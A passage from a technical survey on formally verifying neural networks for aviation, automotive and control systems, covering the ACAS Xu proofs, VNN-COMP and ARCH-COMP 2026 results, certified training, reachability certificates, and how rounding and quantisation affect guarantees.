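| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 2.1 days |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
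| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The two properties were refuted for different reasons. For property 8, the network was at fault because it disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain it. For property 2, they decided that the requirement was at fault, because they considered it acceptable that the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A failed proof can therefore expose a badly written requirement that a successful proof would leave hidden.

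Verification time also depends on the size of the input set. At one test point, Reluplex proved local robustness for δ = 0.01 in six seconds but took about four hours for δ = 0.1.

Ladner and colleagues report on the 2026 competition, which used the same ten properties and checked the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 instances. The competition allowed 116 seconds per instance, whereas the original run times had ranged from seconds to days. Three tools solved all 186 instances, proving 139 and refuting 47. These included property 7 and the four networks that Reluplex had left unfinished on property 1. Faster hardware, better bounds and massively parallel case splitting all contributed to the progress since Reluplex.

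Engineers have since used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, on other aerospace networks. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes how it was used to check a collision avoidance network from Boeing. Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found a case in which the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum permitted distance. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) use Marabou to check the local robustness of networks that detect faults on board a satellite, where failures are costly and hard to address.

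### A trial with the European regulator

ACAS Xu is unusual because a reference table specifies almost everything its network should do. EASA and Collins Aerospace studied a more typical industrial component in a project called Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), which reported in April 2023. The component is a deep learning model that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error does not immediately endanger a flight.

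The project used formal methods to check the estimator's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and statistical techniques to assess data quality. EASA concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of its key certification objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs. The MLEAP project on data and model approval used the results.

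Collins also supplied the use case to VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues describe three convolutional networks for it, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, which are sensor readings over a period of time. The benchmark has three kinds of property:

- Robustness: the estimate must stay close to its original value when 2 to 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: when readings shift by 5% to 20% in a given direction, the estimate must move in the expected direction.
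- If-then rules: when the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in a given range too.

In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 instances, proving 45 properties and refuting 17, so proofs are practical for a component of this kind. But a robustness proof in which at most 16 of at least 400 readings vary does not cover a disturbance that affects all of them, such as a drift in the supply voltage.

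Choosing the input set is harder when sensor readings are correlated. A specification that only gives each reading a range includes combinations that never occur, such as high vibration from a shaft at rest, and the verifier may return one of these as a useless counterexample. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu approximates the ODD with a convex hull, a flat-sided shape described by linear inequalities, which current verifiers accept directly. The hull excludes many impossible combinations, but if engineers build it from recorded data, it may also exclude real conditions missing from that data.

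Cofer, of Collins, considers a proof-based approach feasible even at the highest aviation assurance level, provided the network is small and has a few well-defined numerical inputs. He does not expect complex vision networks to meet the same objectives yet. He made this judgement in 2023, and the tools have improved since, but the distinction between networks that take a few sensor values and networks that take images still holds.

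### What the tools could do in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verification tools, in which the organisers run every tool on machines of equal cost. The 2026 results were announced in Lisbon in July. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total, and each instance consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then scaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100.

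| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Of which proofs | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 0 |
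| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 955 |

The winner solved 94% of the instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation without case splits. It solved 46%, so nearly half of the instances can be solved without sophisticated search.

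Vibecheck, a tool written largely by AI, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers. Vibecheck's score was within 3% of the winner's, and it had no recorded wrong answers, so AI can now produce a competitive verifier quickly. For certification, however, evidence that a tool's answers are correct matters more than how its code was written, and the competition provides only limited evidence of correctness for any tool.

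Formal proof is no longer generally limited to networks of a few thousand neurons, contrary to a common objection. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that exact methods become intractable beyond that size and require access to the network's weights, which makes them unsuitable for most commercial models. But on a competition benchmark of image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 properties and refuted another 33, with a limit of 100 seconds each. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had already removed the properties that a simple relaxation could prove. Network size still affects whether a proof is feasible, as do the size of the input set and the way the network was trained.

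A manufacturer that certifies its own network has the weights needed for verification, but one that buys a network from a supplier may not. These benchmarks are also simpler than the task of a camera in a car. The competition's object detector takes 52 × 52 pixel images, and its designers replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network to make verification feasible.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

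Developers can make proofs easier by changing how they train the network. Ordinary training reduces the loss on each example. Adversarial training looks for a nearby input on which the network does badly and reduces the loss there, but another search might find a worse one. In certified training, the algorithm uses interval propagation or a similar method to calculate an upper bound on the loss over the whole set of nearby inputs, then reduces that bound. The networks in one VNN-COMP benchmark come from a method called MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of the two:

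L = (1 − α) L_adversarial + α L_interval.

A larger α makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate on unaltered inputs, because the interval bound is conservative and penalises some robust networks.

Ladner and colleagues give results for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proved that no permitted change alters the answer. A limit of 2/255 lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 2.

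| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Networks without certified training classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Training for provable robustness therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by at least seven percentage points at a perturbation bound of 2/255 and by more than thirty at 8/255. If either loss carried over to a braking system that must not miss more than 1% of pedestrians, it would be unacceptable.

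The unresolved cases show how much of the shortfall comes from the verifier. If all of them were robust, the wide network at 2/255 would reach 74.6% and the normal one 72.6%, reversing their order. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but α,β-CROWN could not prove it within the time limit. At 8/255, even a perfect verifier could raise the normal network's figure only to 36.8%, so the weakness there is in the network itself.

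### How much a proof is worth

Local robustness does not guarantee correct outputs. A network that reports a pedestrian in every picture is perfectly robust, yet it would make a vehicle brake on an empty road. Certified accuracy also requires the label to be correct, but it still covers only inputs close to the chosen test pictures.

Those surroundings are often tiny. In MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark, networks classify objects in a room while the camera is allowed to move on the order of 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 46 centimetres between frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera, which is about 46,000 times as far as that 0.01 millimetres. A proof over such a small range is a meaningful check for numerical instability, and possibly for sensor noise, but it doesn't cover any change in the scene that a driver would notice.

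Making δ larger does not solve the problem, because a pedestrian who turns sideways changes many pixels by a large amount, and a set that permits any change of that size also contains pictures without a pedestrian. Engineers can describe such changes better with a generative model, a network that produces pictures from a few numbers. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four numbers controlling the surroundings, and draws a camera picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and tries to prove that the estimate always stays close to the distance given to the generator. The two leading tools each settled 20 of the 21 instances, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

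Such a proof covers a range of realistic scenes instead of noise around one photograph, but it applies only to images the generator can produce. If the generator never produces fog, the proof does not cover fog. If it places a vehicle at the wrong distance, the verifier checks the wrong property. Developers still have to test the generator to show that its images match real scenes. Validating this second learned model is easier than defining a vehicle in pixels, but it is not trivial.

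The language for writing specifications has also limited what engineers could prove. The first version of VNN-LIB, the format used in the competition, had no precise grammar and could not express properties involving several networks or nonlinear formulas. Benchmark designers sometimes had to build parts of a requirement into the network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, fixes these problems, and every benchmark in the competition's main track offered a 2.0 version. An engineer can now specify directly that two copies of a network must give similar outputs for any two similar inputs, a global form of robustness that Katz and colleagues could prove only for small networks. Such properties are no easier to prove in the new version, and engineers still have to decide which ones matter for safety.

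Finally, the verifier may be wrong. The counts in the competition table combine false proofs with counterexamples that were invalid or missing, and only false proofs could make an unsafe network look safe. Agate's result came partly from a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Rounding errors can also undermine a proof, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex therefore does not guarantee soundness.

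A tool with few recorded errors may still be unsound, because a false proof usually goes unnoticed until another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs and declares a property proved if the estimated range looks safe. Its developer describes this method as unsound, yet the tool received credit for 204 proofs and had only two wrong answers. To catch such errors, researchers have built benchmarks with known answers. One contains 100 networks derived from 3-SAT problems, half of which have a solution. Another hides counterexamples where the usual searches are unlikely to find them.

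A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the small example above, the proof would list the three cases and the arithmetic that proves the property in each. Where both neurons are active, y = 2x₁, so doubling the inequality x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2, which rules out any value above 2.5. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is correct. An assessor could then accept the result without trusting the millions of operations in the search, or knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

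The main drawback is the length of the proof. Reluplex made about 1.5 million case splits for the 41 networks on which it proved property 1, and a checker would have to process all the resulting cases. Several research groups have built verifiers that produce such proofs, but the organisers of VNN-COMP still call requiring them a long-term goal. Until then, an assessor can ask for the same result from several verifiers, provided they are independent. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, for example, use the same software library to calculate their bounds, so a bug in that library could make both give wrong results.

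## Proving that a network controller keeps a system safe

Each advisory from a collision avoidance network changes where the aircraft will be when the network computes the next one. A proof about individual outputs therefore does not prove that the aircraft stays safe. Suppose a controller has to keep a cart near position 0, and a command u moves the cart from x to x + u. A sensible requirement is that the command always points back towards 0. A network that computes u = −2.5x meets this requirement at every position, but it moves the cart to −1.5x. A cart that starts at 1 goes to −1.5, then to 2.25, and gets further from 0 with every step.

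The controller and the cart form a closed loop. The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as its position and speed. The controller C computes a command from the state, and the dynamics D determine the next state:

xₖ₊₁ = D(xₖ, C(xₖ)).

The reachable set Rₖ contains every state the system can be in after k steps, given a set R₀ of possible starting states. The unsafe set U contains the states that must never occur, such as positions more than 1.5 from the centre. The system is safe for K steps if none of the sets R₀ to R_K overlaps U. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, notes that tools which verify a network in isolation cannot prove this.

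### Following the reachable set

Reachability analysis encloses the states a system can reach, one control step at a time. The tool starts with a simple shape that contains every starting state and bounds the network's output over that shape. It then uses the dynamics to enclose every state that can follow, checks the new shape against the unsafe set, and repeats from there. A physical system also moves between commands, so the tool has to enclose the whole path, not only the end of each step. If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, it may just be too loose, so the tool splits the starting set into smaller pieces or searches for a real violation.

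The cart now starts at a position x in [−1, 1] and has a better network. A verifier has proved that for x between −3 and 3, the command u is within 0.1 of −0.5x. Substituting this into x + u gives a next position of 0.5x ± 0.1. If the tool instead records only that x is in [−1, 1] and u is in [−0.6, 0.6], it must add the two intervals.

| Step | Link between x and u kept | x and u treated as independent |
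|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 1 | [−0.6, 0.6] | [−1.6, 1.6] |
| 2 | [−0.4, 0.4] | [−2.5, 2.5] |
| 3 | [−0.3, 0.3] | [−3.85, 3.85] |

The right-hand column includes the case x = 1 with u = 0.6, although the network's command at x = 1 is always between −0.6 and −0.4. If positions beyond 1.5 are unsafe, the first calculation proves the cart safe, while the second fails to prove this at the first step for the same network.

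Tools use shapes that differ mainly in how they store this link. A zonotope writes every quantity in terms of shared symbols that range over [−1, 1]. The cart starts at x = ε₁, the command is −0.5ε₁ + 0.1ε₂, and their sum is 0.5ε₁ + 0.1ε₂, which cannot exceed 0.6. Each step adds a symbol for the new error, so over a long run the tool must merge symbols, which loses some precision. A star set adds linear constraints on the symbols. If a ReLU is active only for ε₁ ≥ 0, the tool can record that condition exactly and treat the other case separately. A Taylor model expresses the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error. After two steps the cart is at 0.25x₀ ± 0.15, which again gives [−0.4, 0.4]. Polynomials can also represent the curved sets that nonlinear dynamics produce.

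### What the tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous systems, has a category for network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved variant of zonotopes. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the dynamics, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

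| System | State variables | Time horizon | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | Proved by all four tools |
| Cart with rotating weight, three controllers | 4 | 5 or 20 s | 10 or 20 | All proved |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | 50 | Proved by three tools |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | 10 | Depends on the descent rate |
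| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | Proved by three tools |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | 20 | One proved, one refuted |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Refuted |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 30 | Proved by three tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Proved by two tools |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | Unsolved |
| Robot navigation, two controllers | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Both proved |
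| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | Proved only for a smaller starting set |

The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, making them much smaller than the image classifiers that verifiers can handle in isolation. The control loop causes much of the difficulty, because any overestimate of the reachable states in one step enlarges the starting set of the next. Balancing the pole takes 500 steps, and only CORA found a proof, after shrinking the range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its original size. That leaves 0.4⁴, or less than 3%, of the original starting set. The docking benchmark has an unusual nonlinear speed limit and remained unsolved for another year.

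Splitting the starting set helps, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of variables. Halving the range of each of six variables gives 64 pieces. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. The training method can affect the running time more than the choice of tool. CORA took 412 seconds for a navigation controller with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states.

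The collision avoidance benchmark shows why engineers have to check whether the network caused a violation. The aircraft descends towards an intruder about 130 feet below and has to stay more than 100 feet above it for ten seconds. For an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the requirement even for a pilot who always chooses the least helpful acceleration that the advisory permits. At 22.5, the proof holds only if the pilot chooses the middle permitted acceleration. At 25.5 and 28.5, both tools found violations, but the network did not necessarily cause them. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second, even the strongest upward acceleration in the model, a third of gravity, leaves it only 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds, so no advisory could have met the requirement.

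A result can also depend on how engineers model timing. A real digital controller holds each command until it issues the next one. immrax instead models the network as updating its command continuously, and with this model it found a violation for the single pendulum, which the three other tools had proved safe. For the same reason, immrax's proofs apply to a slightly different system from the one in the benchmark.

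The time horizon is a more basic limit. In the cruise control benchmark, the lead car brakes from about 32 m/s, and the proof covers the next five seconds. The lead car is still travelling at about 23 m/s by then, so the proof ends in the middle of the manoeuvre.

### Certificates for all future time

A certificate replaces the step-by-step calculation with a condition on a single step. It is a function V of the state, and the states with V(x) ≤ 0 form the region that the system must never leave. Let h(x) ≤ 0 express the safety constraint, and let f(x) be the next state under the controller. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, require two things of every state x:

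- Constraint satisfaction: if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
- Forward invariance: if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

A system that starts in the region is still there after one step, and therefore after any number of steps, so checking a single step is enough. For the cart, V(x) = |x| − 1 works. Every position in its region, [−1, 1], is safe, and a cart in that region moves to a position within [−0.6, 0.6].

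A barrier function is a certificate that usually meets a stricter version of the second condition, such as V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − α)V(x) with α between 0 and 1. The state may approach the boundary, but more slowly the closer it gets. A Lyapunov function W, used to prove stability, is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For the cart, W(x) = |x| is certain to shrink only when 0.5|x| + 0.1 < |x|, or |x| > 0.2. It therefore proves that the cart settles to within about 0.2 of the target, but not that it comes to rest at the target.

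For complicated systems, finding V is the hard part. One ideal choice is the largest value that h takes on the path from x, which satisfies V(x) = max(h(x), V(f(x))). The traditional method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, computes this V on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need 10¹². Engineers can instead train a network to approximate V, but they have to verify the approximation because it may classify a dangerous state as safe.

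A network can represent a certificate. The cart's V, for example, is max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 1, which is a network with two ReLU neurons. To check forward invariance, engineers combine the certificate, the controller and the dynamics into one larger network that takes x as input and outputs V(x) and V(f(x)). The verifier then searches the whole state space for a point where V(x) is at most zero and V(f(x)) is positive. If it finds one, training continues with that counterexample, and the search repeats until no counterexample remains.

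Yang and colleagues did this for nine control tasks and published them as a benchmark called cersyve. Each certificate has two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

| Task | State variables | Dynamics | Time for the final proof | Share of safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | Linear | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | Nonlinear | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | Nonlinear | 11.6 s | 91% |
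| Lane keeping | 4 | Linear | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 4 | Nonlinear | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Nonlinear | 171.5 s | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | Nonlinear | 48.2 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | Nonlinear | 311.9 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | Linear | 5.5 s | 40% |

The last column shows the drawbacks of a proof. For the robot arm, the certificate covers only 40% of the states from which the controller would stay safe, and a manufacturer could not claim safety for the rest. Verifying the arm also took 15 attempts and 14 minutes of repairs to the certificate, although the final proof was quick. The effort is worthwhile because an unverified certificate can be wrong. An earlier one for the robot dog classed a starting state as safe, but the robot went on to violate its distance limit from that state.

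Some general verifiers can now perform these checks. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all 12 cersyve instances in VNN-COMP 2026, proving six and refuting six. In a benchmark on Lyapunov functions for a quadrotor, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and no other tool proved any.

In both benchmarks, however, a trained network approximates any nonlinear dynamics. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch with real robots and verify the approximate system. A manufacturer also needs a bound on the difference. The cart's next position is at most 0.6 from the centre and the certificate's region extends to 1, so the proof holds for any modelling error of up to 0.4 per step. Worn brakes or an unusual load could cause a larger error, which the verifier cannot detect.

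Engineers can also reuse existing safety proofs instead of training a certificate. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) takes these proofs from the control theory literature and uses a verifier to check that the network acts within the limits they allow. This works only where someone has already proved a suitable result.

### Controllers that use a camera

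If the controller receives a camera image instead of the system's state, the model of the control loop must also include the camera and account for how the image varies with the state and with surrounding conditions such as light and weather.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a generative model, like the one described earlier that draws vehicles at a given distance. The controller steers a taxiing aircraft using greyscale pictures of 8 × 16 pixels. The generator draws these pictures from four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers that represent variation in the scene. With four inputs to analyse instead of 128 pixels, ordinary reachability analysis applies. The paper proves that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre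 for every picture the generator can draw.

To test the generator, they measured how far each training picture was from the nearest picture it could produce. This can show that the generator has learned its data badly, but not that the data lacks important conditions. All 10,000 pictures came from a flight simulator and a single 200-metre stretch of runway.

The method also lost precision, as in the cart example, because it bounded the steering command for each small cell of states and then ignored which command belonged to which state. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) presents a method that keeps track of this link and joins several control steps into one large network before computing bounds. For the taxiing aircraft, the older method's final reachable set was 175% larger than the new method's. The paper also covers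 an emergency braking system whose generated pictures have about 3,000 values, 24 times as many as the aircraft's. The older method could not prove any starting state of the braking system safe, while the new one made the analysis possible.

Bounding the taxiing controller has since become routine. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether its output stays within a margin of a linear formula, the same form of bound as the cart's −0.5x ± 0.1. Nine tools solved all 60 instances in 2026. Larger pictures remain hard to handle. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) finds that a wide cell of states produces a wide range of pixel values, which loosens the bounds on the command, while narrow cells multiply the computation. The paper's generator draws exactly one picture for each state, which simplifies the proof but leaves out changes in light or weather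 that occur while the state stays the same.

For simple scenes, geometry can replace a trained generator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) bounds each pixel by calculating how objects in the scene move, and obtains sound reachable sets for three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. These tasks use simulated scenes with a few known objects, and a real street can't be described that way.

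The other approach leaves images out of the proof and assumes a limit on the perception error. Suppose the position given to the cart's controller is wrong by at most ε. The next position is then 0.5x ± (0.1 + 0.5ε), so the cart stays in [−1, 1] as long as ε ≤ 0.8, which becomes the accuracy requirement for the camera. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to more complex controllers and gets tighter guarantees than set-based tools, but leaves probabilistic errors to future work.

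*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) calls such an assumption a perception contract. It must be strict enough for the safety proof and loose enough to cover everything the real perception system does. Researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, but they can check that coverage only on recorded examples. The proof applies only if the error stays within the limit in every frame. If the error exceeds the limit in one frame in a thousand, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second breaks the assumption about every 33 seconds. A single bad frame may do no harm, but the proof no longer rules harm out. Error limits also work better for estimates than for detections. They can account for a lane camera that misjudges the car's position by 20 centimetres, but a braking camera that misses a pedestrian gives no distance at all, so no value of ε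 covers that case.

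## Keeping a guarantee when the model is converted for the device

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but the braking camera runs a program, and several tools alter the network before that program reaches the chip. A proof about the formula therefore supports a claim about the car only if engineers can bound how much those changes affect the output.

### From the training framework to the chip

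Developers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch and export it to ONNX, a common file format that describes a network as a graph of operators such as convolution or ReLU. Other tools then shrink the network and translate it into machine code.

| Step | What can change the output | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Export to a model file | The exporter drops a setting or picks an operator that behaves slightly differently | The training team compares the outputs of both versions |
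| Operator fusion, which merges successive operations | Different rounding, or an incorrect merging rule | The tool's supplier proves the rule, or the software team compares outputs |
| Pruning, which removes weights | The network computes a different function | The training team repeats its tests and proofs |
| Quantisation, which replaces real values with low-precision ones | Rounding, and clipping of values outside the chosen range | The training team repeats its tests, or a verifier bounds the difference |
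| Code generation | A wrongly translated operator, or a different order of additions | The software team reviews and tests the code against the model file |
| Compilation | Combined or reordered operations, or different intermediate precision | The software team tests on the target processor or uses a verified compiler |
| Accelerator library | The vendor's choice of algorithm, precision and order | Mainly the vendor, because the manufacturer often has no source code |

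Fusion is mostly harmless to the guarantee. Many vision networks rescale a layer's result z = wx + b by computing γ(z − μ)/σ + β, where the Greek letters are constants after training. A tool can eliminate this separate step by changing the weight to γw/σ and the bias to γ(b − μ)/σ + β. The two versions are equal over real numbers and differ only in rounding on the device. An incorrect merging rule would be more serious. *TensorRight* (Arora et al., 2025) presents an automated way to verify such rewrites.

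Pruning changes the function the network computes. If a neuron's inputs are at most 1, removing 20 weights of size 0.01 can shift its sum by 0.2. Developers often then retrain the remaining weights, which produces a new network that earlier proofs do not cover. It therefore makes sense to finish pruning before verification starts.

The draft aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324, requires a model description to link training and implementation. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, set out how precise this description can be. Mathematical formulas alone don't specify the number format. Developers have to choose one and specify what happens to results outside its range. In 8-bit integers, for example, 127 + 1 might become −128 or stay at 127. A more detailed description also fixes the order of every addition and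 the approximation for functions such as the exponential. The most detailed description assigns each operation to a hardware unit, so that the device can match the training framework to the last bit. The engineers, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, consider this level of detail very costly because developers would have to reverse-engineer one version of a framework that changes regularly.

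### Rounding and the order of operations

The usual 32-bit floating-point format stores about seven decimal digits. Just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), it can represent only every second whole number, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 changes nothing. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 therefore gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the processor subtracts first. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use examples like this to explain why a property proved for a network's formula can fail in the program that computes it. A neuron may add hundreds of products, and on parallel hardware the order of addition can vary between runs.

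Compilers add further differences. Many processors can compute x × y + z in one operation that rounds only at the end. With three significant digits and separate operations, 1.01 × 1.01 rounds to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. The combined operation keeps the exact product, 1.0201, and gives 0.0001. Some processors also hold intermediate results at higher precision and round them only when the compiler moves them to memory.

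Rounding can break even a simple property. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the 32-bit version can decrease. When x rises from 15 to about 15.000003, the output falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

Rounding errors this small matter only when a value is close to a limit. If a neuron has 100 inputs of size at most 1 and weights of size at most 0.5, the rounding error of its 32-bit sum cannot exceed about 0.0003, whatever the order of the additions. That error cannot invalidate a property proved with a much larger margin, at least for that sum.

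In earlier years, the organisers of VNN-COMP let a counterexample violate the specification by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule for 2026. The input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of a standard program for running ONNX models, ONNX Runtime 1.26.0. If this output misses the conditions for a counterexample by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its answer does not count against another tool's proof. The organisers concede that verdicts this close to a boundary can depend on numerical details. Using the same software version makes the verdicts reproducible, but a manufacturer's device may still behave differently.

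Manino and colleagues encountered such differences when they translated competition networks into C. Of 208 properties that verifiers had refuted, two had no counterexample that still worked in the C program. A verified property can also fail once the network is implemented, which is more dangerous. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how to construct images that use rounding to defeat a verified robustness guarantee. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes completely with the order or precision of the device's arithmetic, and every verifier they tested missed this. This attack requires a malicious developer, so it matters most to manufacturers that buy networks from others.

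### How far 8-bit quantisation can shift a sum

Quantisation usually causes much larger errors than 32-bit rounding. In a common version, the conversion tool divides each value v by a scale s, rounds to the nearest integer and clamps the result to the available range:

q = clamp(round(v/s), −127, 127).

The device then calculates with q, which stands for the value s × q. For the neuron with 100 inputs, the scale is 1/127 for the inputs and 0.5/127 for the weights. Rounding moves a value by at most half a scale step, or 0.0039 for an input x and 0.0020 for a weight w. If x̂ and ŵ are the rounded values, the error in one product is

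|x̂ŵ − xw| ≤ |ŵ| × |x̂ − x| + |x| × |ŵ − w| ≤ 0.5 × 0.0039 + 1 × 0.0020 ≈ 0.0039.

Over 100 products, this adds up to about 0.39. The addition itself causes no further error, because 32-bit integers can hold the total exactly.

Suppose the sum must stay positive. If a verifier has proved that it always exceeds 0.5 before quantisation, it will still exceed 0.1 afterwards. If the proved minimum is only 0.2, the sum may still stay positive on the device, but the proof no longer guarantees it. When the property compares two such sums, both can shift, so the proved margin between them must be at least 0.79 for the guarantee to carry over.

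If the inputs and weights are spread evenly over their ranges and the rounding errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total error is about 0.009, some forty times less than the worst case. An 8-bit network can therefore score almost as well as the original in ordinary tests. However, conversion fixes the rounding errors in the weights. If the signs of an input's values match the signs of those errors, their effects all add up and shift the sum by about 0.1, even if the input itself needs no rounding. A proof has to cover such inputs, although random tests will hardly ever include them.

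The simple bound also grows quickly with depth. If 100 neurons are each off by up to 0.39 and feed the next neuron through weights of 0.5, the bound on the error in that neuron's sum is 19.5. This is far too pessimistic because the 100 neurons share the same inputs and cannot all reach their worst error independently. Tools need to track these dependencies to get useful results.

Finally, the calculation assumes that no value exceeds the range, which developers often set from sample data. If the range ends at 1 and the device later receives an input of 1.5, it stores 1 instead. With a weight of 0.5, this error alone shifts the sum by 0.25.

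### Carrying the guarantee over

Developers can reserve part of the permitted error for the conversion. For example, Valot and colleagues tested a network that estimates an aircraft's weight. Its mean absolute error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, so the converted network still meets the limit if no output changes by more than 0.017. They repeated this calculation for seven other measures of accuracy, and the strictest allowed outputs to change by at most 0.008. Then they ran the network on the 4,288 test samples in different number formats.

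| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
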